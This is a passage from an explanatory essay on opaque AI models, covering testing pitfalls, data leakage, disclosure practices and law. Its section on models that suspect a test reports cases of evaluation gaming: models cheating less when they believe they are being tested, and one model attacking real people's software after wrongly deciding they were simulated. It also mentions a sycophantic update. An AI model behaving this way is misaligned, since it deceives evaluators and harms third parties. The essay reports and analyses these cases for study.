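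Other results are mixed. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* cites a study in which readable models found star clusters about as well as existing methods did, but it also cites particle physicists who expect readable models to perform worse in general. It adds that readable models take more expert work to build. A bank can afford to pay for that work for a model that decides thousands of loans.

In the 2019 paper that Peters quotes, Rudin limited the claim about accuracy to structured data whose variables already mean something, such as income or missed payments. Images are different because a single pixel means almost nothing. For these, Rudin's group built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph, such as the wing pattern, with parts of training photographs. Its accuracy was within a few percentage points of that of ordinary networks. People can see which parts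 were matched, but the similarity scores still come from a neural network, so the system is only partly readable. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues found that changes as minor as image compression could alter these scores in ways people would not expect.

The case is weaker still for language. The readable model trained on children's stories shows that specialised neurons are possible on a small scale, but no one has built a fully readable model that can do the work of a leading chatbot. A bank may be able to avoid the problem by splitting the task. A language model could extract the income and payment history from an applicant's documents, and a short formula could then use them to score the applicant. Staff could check the extracted facts against the documents, and anyone could read the formula.

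### Evidence about the world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that *link uncertainty*, rather than opacity, stops scientists from understanding the world through a model. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about. In Sullivan's example of a skin cancer classifier, dermatologists already have good evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to disease. A model meant to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces had no comparable support, and a complete account of its weights would not have provided that evidence.

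The second example is convincing, because knowing how a model works does not show that its patterns reflect real causes. The first is less convincing, because if the skin cancer model relies on dermatologists' ink marks, the evidence about lesions doesn't apply to it. Researchers have to know something about what the model uses before they can say which link needs evidence. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart likewise argue, against Sullivan, that poor understanding of a network limits what scientists can understand with it. Ratti (2026) adds in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that shortcuts are hard to anticipate because the patterns often match no human concept.

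### When tests do not resemble use

The bank's five-year record covers only borrowers whom the network approved, so the bank cannot tell from it whether the network has been refusing applicants who would have repaid. The bank could find out by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, though it would probably lose money on some of them.

A test can also mislead when the mix of applicants changes, a kind of distribution shift. Suppose 95% of the people in the bank's test set have lived in the country for years and 5% arrived recently. Model A is right about 96% of the long-term residents but only 50% of the newcomers, while Model B is right about 93% of each group. Model A does slightly better on the test, with 93.7% overall against 93%. The bank then opens a branch where 40% of applicants are newcomers. If each model's accuracy within each group stays the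 same, Model A will be right about only 77.6% of applicants there, and Model B about 93%.

| Model | Long-term residents | Newcomers | Score on the test set | Score at the new branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 50% | 93.7% | 77.6% |
| B | 93% | 93% | 93.0% | 93.0% |

A bank that chose by test score would pick model A. Neither model changed between the test and the new branch. Scoring the two groups separately would have exposed the problem, but only if someone had thought to divide the applicants that way and the test set had included enough newcomers.

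If a model makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen cases, its users can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n, or 0.6% for 500 cases. This assumes that future cases will come from the same population as the test cases, which more tests on that population cannot establish.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* gives an example from cosmology. Researchers trained a model on simulated galaxies to estimate how much matter a universe contains, and it came within about 10% of the right answer from a single galaxy. But a model trained on galaxies from either of two sets of simulations failed on galaxies from the other. Because the model was opaque, the researchers could not easily tell which difference between the simulations had caused the failure. A good score on either set would therefore be weak evidence that the model works on real galaxies.

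Human review can catch some of the errors that tests miss. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine a security system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard who has time to check the video can see that there is no weapon. If the same system controls a weapon that fires automatically, nobody can check before it fires. A loan officer who sees only the network's score has no separate evidence to check it against, so adding that officer to the process would do little good.

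### Models that suspect a test

A drug works the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, and the bank's credit network gives the same score to the same form every time. But a language model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in some of Anthropic's tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it takes a situation to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of test cases, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 1%. In ordinary use, where it might rarely suspect a test, the rate could be close to 10%. But a model can also suspect a test and behave as it would have anyway, so how often it suspects a test does not show how misleading the results are.

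Anthropic examined whether awareness of being tested affected the behaviour of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator examined the model's internal states during automated tests, and a judge scored whether this awareness had shaped a specific choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

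A small experiment on another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, did measure a change. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, whose rates were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, which peralice chose because it gave the most telling result in an earlier study.

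A model's suspicion that a situation is simulated can also make it behave worse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, the earlier model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they relied on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

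Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test. This removes much of the evidence that would show these models are reliable, though it does not refute computational reliabilism, which requires only that the process be reliable. Developers can get better evidence by checking a sample of what a model does in real use, although some harm may occur before they find it.

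### Images of black holes

Astronomy offers a good example of what relying on an opaque method might require. The Event Horizon Telescope links radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes. Its measurements have large gaps, so many images fit the same data, and algorithms have to fill in what is missing. The analysis is slow. The image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 published in 2019 used data from 2017, and an image from the 2018 data did not appear until 2024. Neural networks could speed up the work.

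In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, the philosophers Juliusz Doboszewski and Jamee Elder propose four conditions for trusting such methods:

1. The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of biases that their choices may introduce.
3. They test the method on objects that astronomers have already studied by other means.
4. When they apply it to something new, its results agree with those of independent methods.

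The first three conditions are enough for monitoring a known black hole at a familiar level of detail, but the fourth is necessary for sharper images or new kinds of object. If the relevant ones hold, Doboszewski and Elder see little need for the method to be explainable.

Their most troublesome example is PRIMO, a method that is not a neural network and that people can largely follow. It produced a version of the M87 image about twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots which fine details tend to accompany which coarse ones, and used those patterns to fill the gaps. No simulation of this general type matched all 11 observational constraints for the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, and astronomers could not tell whether the physics, the measurements or the calculations were at fault. The simulations fit M87 better, but PRIMO's developers had set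 the black hole's mass partly from the earlier analysis of the same 2017 data, so agreement with the earlier image is weak confirmation.

In PRIMO's favour, it could also reconstruct images, though less efficiently, after training on random blobs instead of simulated black holes. Doboszewski and Elder still conclude that details finer than the telescopes could resolve are unreliable, because no independent method can check them.

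The fourth condition would be hard for the bank to meet. Ten networks trained on the same loan records may agree because they all learned the same shortcut. The random sample of loans to refused applicants would provide more independent evidence. Doboszewski and Elder also acknowledge that the stakes differ. A biased image of a black hole is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a person awaiting sentencing may have a right to know the reasons for the decision, and a model's good record does not provide those reasons.

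### Results that work but teach nothing

Even a perfectly reliable model may not give scientists the understanding they want. Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht*, a German magazine article, reports that AI found a better design for gravitational wave detectors, but that nobody understands why it works. A working detector might satisfy an engineer, but the physicist Mario Krenn wants more. He expects that computers will, probably soon, produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand, and he considers this unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand. Krenn calls it the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), but thinks that new tools, perhaps themselves AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

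Been Kim of Google DeepMind has tried teaching people what a network has learned. Chess grandmasters studied puzzles chosen to illustrate ideas from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing. They got better at solving such puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas, though it was hard to judge how completely. A chess player can practise an idea without being able to put it into words. According to Newsroom America, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably not be satisfied with methods they could not fully explain to their colleagues.

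## What are researchers and developers asked to disclose, and does it help?

Scientists who study people usually have to describe the study to participants and to an ethics committee before it begins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics*, informed consent means that people take part voluntarily and know enough about the risks and benefits. The researcher explains the purpose, methods and possible outcomes, and the committee decides whether the plan is acceptable. Both steps assume that the researcher can say beforehand how the study will use the data.

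### Consent to a use nobody can describe yet

Suppose university researchers ask a bank's customers for copies of their complaint letters, to train a model that recognises angry ones. The researchers can tell customers the model's purpose but not which patterns it will pick up, and one of these might be a sign of illness or debt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work on organisations that use AI to infer people's mental health or sexual orientation from data that looks harmless, such as search queries. A customer who agreed to a study of anger has not obviously agreed to such inferences. Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz asked in 2014 how anyone could give notice of, and get consent for, queries that nobody has thought of yet.

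Study participants can normally withdraw, but this is also harder once a model has been trained on their data. The university can delete a customer's letters from its files, but the trained weights still reflect them, and the model may have memorised some passages. Retraining without the letters would solve this, but it is expensive. Cheaper methods of removing the letters' influence are less reliable, since some appear to suppress what the model learned instead of removing it.

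Researchers who use data from the internet often don't ask for consent. In the United States they generally agree that public posts don't require it. In an experiment published in 2014, Facebook altered what nearly 690,000 users saw to study whether emotions spread between people. Its defenders first pointed to the site's terms of service, a document of more than 9,000 words that mentioned research only in passing. It later emerged that the policy in force during the experiment had not mentioned research.

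Ethics committees also have trouble with AI research. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) points out that they traditionally review a project only once, before it starts, although many of the harms become evident later. Many guidelines also exempt research on publicly available data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2019 study of committees at 77 American institutions, in which only 25% felt prepared to evaluate projects that rely on big data and 6% had adequate tools for it. The committees also disagreed about what to do. In one scenario, researchers wanted to predict elections by collecting readers' comments and usernames from newspaper websites, against the sites' terms. A third of respondents expected their committee to require a full review, 21% expected a quick review and 18% expected an exemption. The other 28% thought the project was not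 research on human subjects.

Only part of the difficulty of getting consent comes from opacity. Even if the university's model were a formula with two weights, the researchers couldn't ask ten million strangers for permission to use their posts. In a small study, they can easily ask the volunteers, but they don't know what they are asking permission for. Biobanks, which store blood and tissue for later research, have faced this second problem for years. Many ask for broad consent to future studies of a stated kind and have a committee approve each one. The university could do something similar and tell customers that it doesn't know what else the model might learn from their letters.

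### Questions at every stage

The Association of Internet Researchers, an academic society, published the third version of its ethical guidelines in 2020. The guidelines treat ethics as a series of judgements that researchers make repeatedly, from design through data collection and analysis to publication. They say that researchers cannot get consent from everyone in a very large dataset, and describe two partial substitutes. Researchers can remove identifying details early and store the data securely, or they can ask particular people for consent before publishing their words or pictures. A companion text by Anja Bechmann and Bendert Zevenbergen extends the guidelines to machine learning.

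Removing identifying details protects people less than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists cases in which outsiders used postcodes, web searches or film ratings to identify people in supposedly anonymous data. It also reports that Katherine Carpenter and David Dittrich proposed that committees spend less effort on consent and more on who might be harmed, including people the researchers never deal with. For the letters, that would mean asking what an insurer or an abusive partner could do with the finished model.

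The UK Statistics Authority's *Ethical considerations in the use of Machine Learning for research and statistics* (2021) makes the most concrete requests. Under this guidance, researchers who choose an opaque model over a more explainable one should say in plain language why they chose it and what advantages make up for the lost explainability. They should name the training data and its known limitations, and say whether other studies have validated it. The guidance also suggests that they state clearly why they believe their conclusions are valid, and what "valid" means for their purpose. Publishing the algorithm is useful, but the Authority warns that it doesn't make research transparent, because many people can't interpret an algorithm. Members of the public are more likely to want to know why the study matters, what its limits are and whether anyone could identify them.

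These requests suit opaque models because researchers can meet them without understanding the weights. The university can explain why it did not use a list of angry words, and how much less accurate the list would have been, even though it cannot explain how its model detects anger. If the list would have been almost as accurate, the decision to use the model is hard to defend.

The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that committees review risky projects more than once, for example when researchers collect the data and again before they publish. Nobody can know at the first review what the letter model will learn, but at the second the committee could ask whether the model's scores also track illness and whether it reproduces whole sentences from the letters. The institute based its recommendations on a literature review, workshops with 42 people from research institutions and eight interviews.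 These provide good evidence about the problems committees face, but the institute did not compare committees that reviewed projects twice with committees that reviewed them once.

### Datasheets, model cards and checklists

Electronic components come with datasheets that describe how they behave and under what conditions. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the same for datasets. A *datasheet* answers a standard set of questions about why people created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses suit it, and who maintains it. The next year Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards*, short documents that state a model's intended uses, training and test data, and known limitations. They also asked developers to report test results separately for different groups of people and different conditions.

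A datasheet for the chest X-rays could have included a warning that pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the other. A model card for the bank's Model A could have reported its poor results for newcomers, if the bank had thought to score them separately. Neither document would have shown what the pneumonia network or Model A relied on, because such documents record only what people chose or measured.

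Developers also leave much of the form blank. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Fewer than half of the models had a card, but those that did accounted for about 90% of downloads. Developers usually filled in the section on training, and were least likely to fill in the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact. A bank would most need the evaluation and limitations sections before using someone else's model.

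Conferences can put more pressure on researchers, who want their papers accepted. In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist and a policy that encouraged authors to submit their code. Joelle Pineau and colleagues reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from less than half the year before to nearly three quarters. Sharing code was already becoming more common, so the new rules may not explain the whole increase.

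Scientists in other fields who use machine learning have a longer checklist called REFORMS, which 19 researchers from several disciplines published in 2024. Its 32 questions cover a study's goals, data, modelling and limits. Some concern *data leakage*, an error that makes a model look more accurate than it is.

### How an answer leaks into a test

Leakage occurs when a model benefits during training or testing from information it would not have in use. Suppose an analyst at the bank has 1,000 loan records, 200 of which lack an income. The analyst fills each gap with the average income of borrowers who had the same outcome, which is 39,800 for those who defaulted and 40,100 for those who repaid. The analyst divides the records into a training set and a test set only after filling the gaps.

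The two averages are so close that income tells the bank almost nothing about repayment. But a flexible model can learn that an income of exactly 39,800 means default and exactly 40,100 means repayment. It will then be right about every test record with a filled-in income. If it is right about 70% of the others, its test accuracy will be

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%

When a new applicant leaves the income field blank, the bank doesn't know the outcome, so it has to fill the gap some other way and the extra six points disappear. The analyst could have avoided this by dividing the records first and filling the gaps with a single average from the training set.

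Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found a similar error in research on predicting civil wars. One study had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, so the filled-in values carried information about where wars had broken out. Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers whose code and data were available and found leakage in four. These were the four that claimed complex models were much better than logistic regression, and the advantage disappeared once the errors were corrected.

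Their 2023 paper also collected other researchers' reports of leakage, which covered 294 papers in 17 fields. A later list on their website reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals count only errors that someone looked for and found, so they do not show what proportion of papers are affected.

Leakage is one of the strongest reasons to publish code. The phrase "we filled in missing values" in a paper could describe the right procedure or the wrong one, and the code for the two might differ only in the order of two lines. An outsider who has the code can find the mistake without understanding the model, because the faulty step is in code that people wrote. Leakage also weakens the argument that a good test record can substitute for an explanation, since the record itself may be wrong.

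### Studies that rest on a closed model

Many researchers now use a company's language model as a research tool, for instance to label thousands of letters as angry or calm. They send text to the company's servers but don't have the model's weights. If the company changes the model, the researchers may not be able to repeat their own study.

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou measured how much such a model can change. In March 2023, GPT-4 correctly distinguished prime numbers from other numbers 84% of the time. In June, the version OpenAI offered under the same name was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Part of the reason was that the newer version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step, which suggests that a different prompt might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. But a researcher who reused the March prompt in June would have got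 much worse labels without any warning that the model had changed.

Companies also retire models. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users a few days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that about a hundred academic papers had used. After complaints, it kept access open for researchers. Dated versions, which the company promises not to alter, protect researchers from unannounced changes, but only until the company withdraws them.

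Researchers who run a study of this kind can't repeat it, and they also can't check whether their test questions were in the training data, so a high score may reflect memorization. They can't compare the model with an earlier version neuron by neuron, or trace an answer to its sources. If they keep every prompt, answer and date, others can check the analysis but not the model itself. Repeating the main result on a model with downloadable weights is a better safeguard, because anyone can keep a copy of those weights.

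Developers who release a model's weights usually don't disclose its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Few releases include their data and code, as Olmo 3 did.

### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on what they disclose about their main models. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computation, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and effects. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies and the models they offered in spring 2025. Two team members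 scored every indicator separately and then settled their disagreements.

Six companies have been in all three editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

IBM scored 95 points in 2025, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computation they used, and how people use their models. Midjourney and Mistral scored nothing on the 34 indicators about resources, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored three or fewer. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

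The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline in transparency. Only nine indicators stayed the same between the two editions, and 55 were new. The team also raised its standards. In 2024 a company could earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The set of companies changed too, and the four that the team scored for the first time all did badly. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell about six points, from 55 to 49. Seven of them scored lower, while IBM and Writer scored higher.

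Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said it did not regard itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

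The scores partly reflect how much effort a company puts into the index. After seeing their first scores, companies sent corrections and new information that raised the average by almost ten points. A company can also earn a point for saying that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it. This is fair, since it tells outsiders whom to ask, but a point doesn't always mean that the information itself was disclosed.

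Almost everything in the index concerns secrecy. IBM's 95 points mean that outsiders can learn a great deal about how it built and released its model, but its engineers may still be unable to say why the model gives a certain answer. Companies' disclosure can be tracked over time, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, finds that nobody collects the standardised data needed to do the same for explainability.

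### What the law requires

EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what that means, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian a contract costing ten euros a month. The company had relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

The court ruled that the person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in a form they can understand. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The court suggested that a company could instead say how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that objects because of trade secrets has to show the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

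The ruling mainly reduces secrecy, and because it requires disclosures to be intelligible, it also helps people who can't read code. It does less to reduce opacity that comes from the model itself. The court's suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation, which a lender can produce without understanding the network. This is still a better requirement than a list of importance scores, because a regulator with access to the model can check the explanation.

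The EU AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation of some individual decisions. The right covers decisions made using systems that the act classes as high-risk, which include most credit scoring of individuals. A person significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the rule in the Austrian case, the right can apply when a person made the final decision with the system's help.

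The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone those for uses such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the act, which the postponement does not mention. But the postponed chapter defines which systems are high-risk, so the right may have little practical effect before then. This right, too, mainly counters secrecy. An organisation could truthfully explain that a network's score counted for half of its decision without knowing why the network gave that score.

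Since August 2025, the act has required developers of new general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the requirement since August 2026. Developers use the Commission's template to list their main datasets, the kinds of data they licensed or collected from users, and, for text and images taken from the web, the top 10% of internet domains by volume. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

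California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. Developers have to post a high-level summary of their datasets that states, among other things, where the data came from, roughly how many items it contains, whether it includes personal information or copyrighted work, and whether they used synthetic data. xAI sued to block the law shortly before it took effect, arguing that it would force the company to give away trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

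Both laws can reduce secrecy about sources. For example, a photographer could learn from a summary that a developer had used a certain collection of images. The laws may also make developers keep better records, which would help their own staff later. But a summary describes a dataset only in general terms. A summary of C4 could have mentioned the list of banned words, but readers would still not have learned how unevenly the list affected different dialects. Neither law covers which patterns in the data a model came to use.

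### Seeing a system and holding someone to account

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford dispute two assumptions that people who ask for transparency often make: that seeing inside a system is enough to understand it, and that understanding it is enough to make its owners answer for it. They list ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. For example, an organisation can hide what matters by releasing so much material that nobody can find it, a system may change faster than anyone can inspect it, and disclosure achieves little if the people who receive the information have no power to act on it.

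The Alignment Research Center could see every weight in its 432-weight network but still could not fully explain it. Even when disclosure does help people understand a decision, they may not benefit. Suppose a bank announces that its model refuses most applicants under 25. The applicants now understand the rule, but they are no better off if every other bank does the same and no law forbids it.

Ananny and Crawford argue that people should look across a system, at the organisations and people who build it, run it and live with its results, instead of only inside the code. People can then hold a bank responsible without understanding its network. They can ask who decided to use the network, what else the bank considered, which tests it ran, whether those included newcomers, and how it responded to complaints. The UK Statistics Authority takes this approach. It asks for regular audits, a clear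 statement of what a model is for, and a continuous chain of human responsibility throughout the model's life, with a record of who did what.

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are usually responsible only for what they could control or foresee, and that the makers of a learning machine can't fully do either. He concluded that nobody would be to blame for some harms, and called this a "responsibility gap".

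The size of the gap depends on the case. It is reasonable to ask OpenAI's developers why they released their flattering 2025 update without testing for sycophancy, a problem they already knew about. The first team to fine-tune a model on insecure code had no such warning, so nobody could fairly blame them for failing to predict the results. A company that did the same today without running the published tests would have a weaker excuse. Each unexpected result that researchers publish therefore narrows the gap for later developers, as long as someone keeps track of what a careful developer ought to know.

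The law can also require compensation for harm without finding anyone at fault. The EU's revised rules on defective products, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, cover software, including AI. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology is so complex that proving this would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. So in these claims, opacity can weaken the company's case instead of the victim's. The rules cover injuries, damage to property and lost data, but not the refusal of a loan.

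Responsibility of this kind still depends on disclosure. To judge the bank's conduct, a regulator needs the test results, the complaints and the minutes of the meeting where the bank approved the model far more than the model's weights. Ananny and Crawford show that seeing inside a model is not enough, but their argument doesn't justify letting the bank keep those records private.

### Has disclosure changed what companies do?

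The best evidence on whether disclosure helps comes from tests that outsiders ran and published. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. All three companies' products made few mistakes on lighter-skinned men, but IBM's misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test after the companies had updated their products, and found that the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

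They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. Those companies' products misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively. This is what one would expect if being named had led the other companies to improve, but the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the companies differed in other ways and some may already have been working on improvements. For the first study, Buolamwini and Gebru needed access to the products and a set of photographs with a fair mix of faces, but not the companies' weights or training data.

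Something similar happened with the American health software that underestimated how sick Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues reported the problem to the manufacturer, which confirmed it on its own data from 3.7 million patients. A version that predicted health as well as cost reduced the disparity by 84%. LAION likewise withdrew its list of images as soon as the Stanford audit found links to images of child abuse.

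There is less evidence about the effects of disclosures that companies write themselves. Wan and colleagues report that in 2024 companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the index's indicators, and that some set up internal procedures for doing so. This shows that a public ranking can get companies to disclose more, at least for a year. It doesn't show that any of them collected data or tested models differently as a result. As an experiment, Liang's team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none. Downloads of those models then tended to rise, which suggests that users notice documentation, though not that they choose safer models because of it.

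A disclosure law can also produce few disclosures. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish the results of a bias audit. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found audits on 18 of them. The law largely lets employers decide whether it covers their tools, so the researchers couldn't tell which of the other 373 were breaking the law and which were exempt. An employer that expects a bad audit result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.
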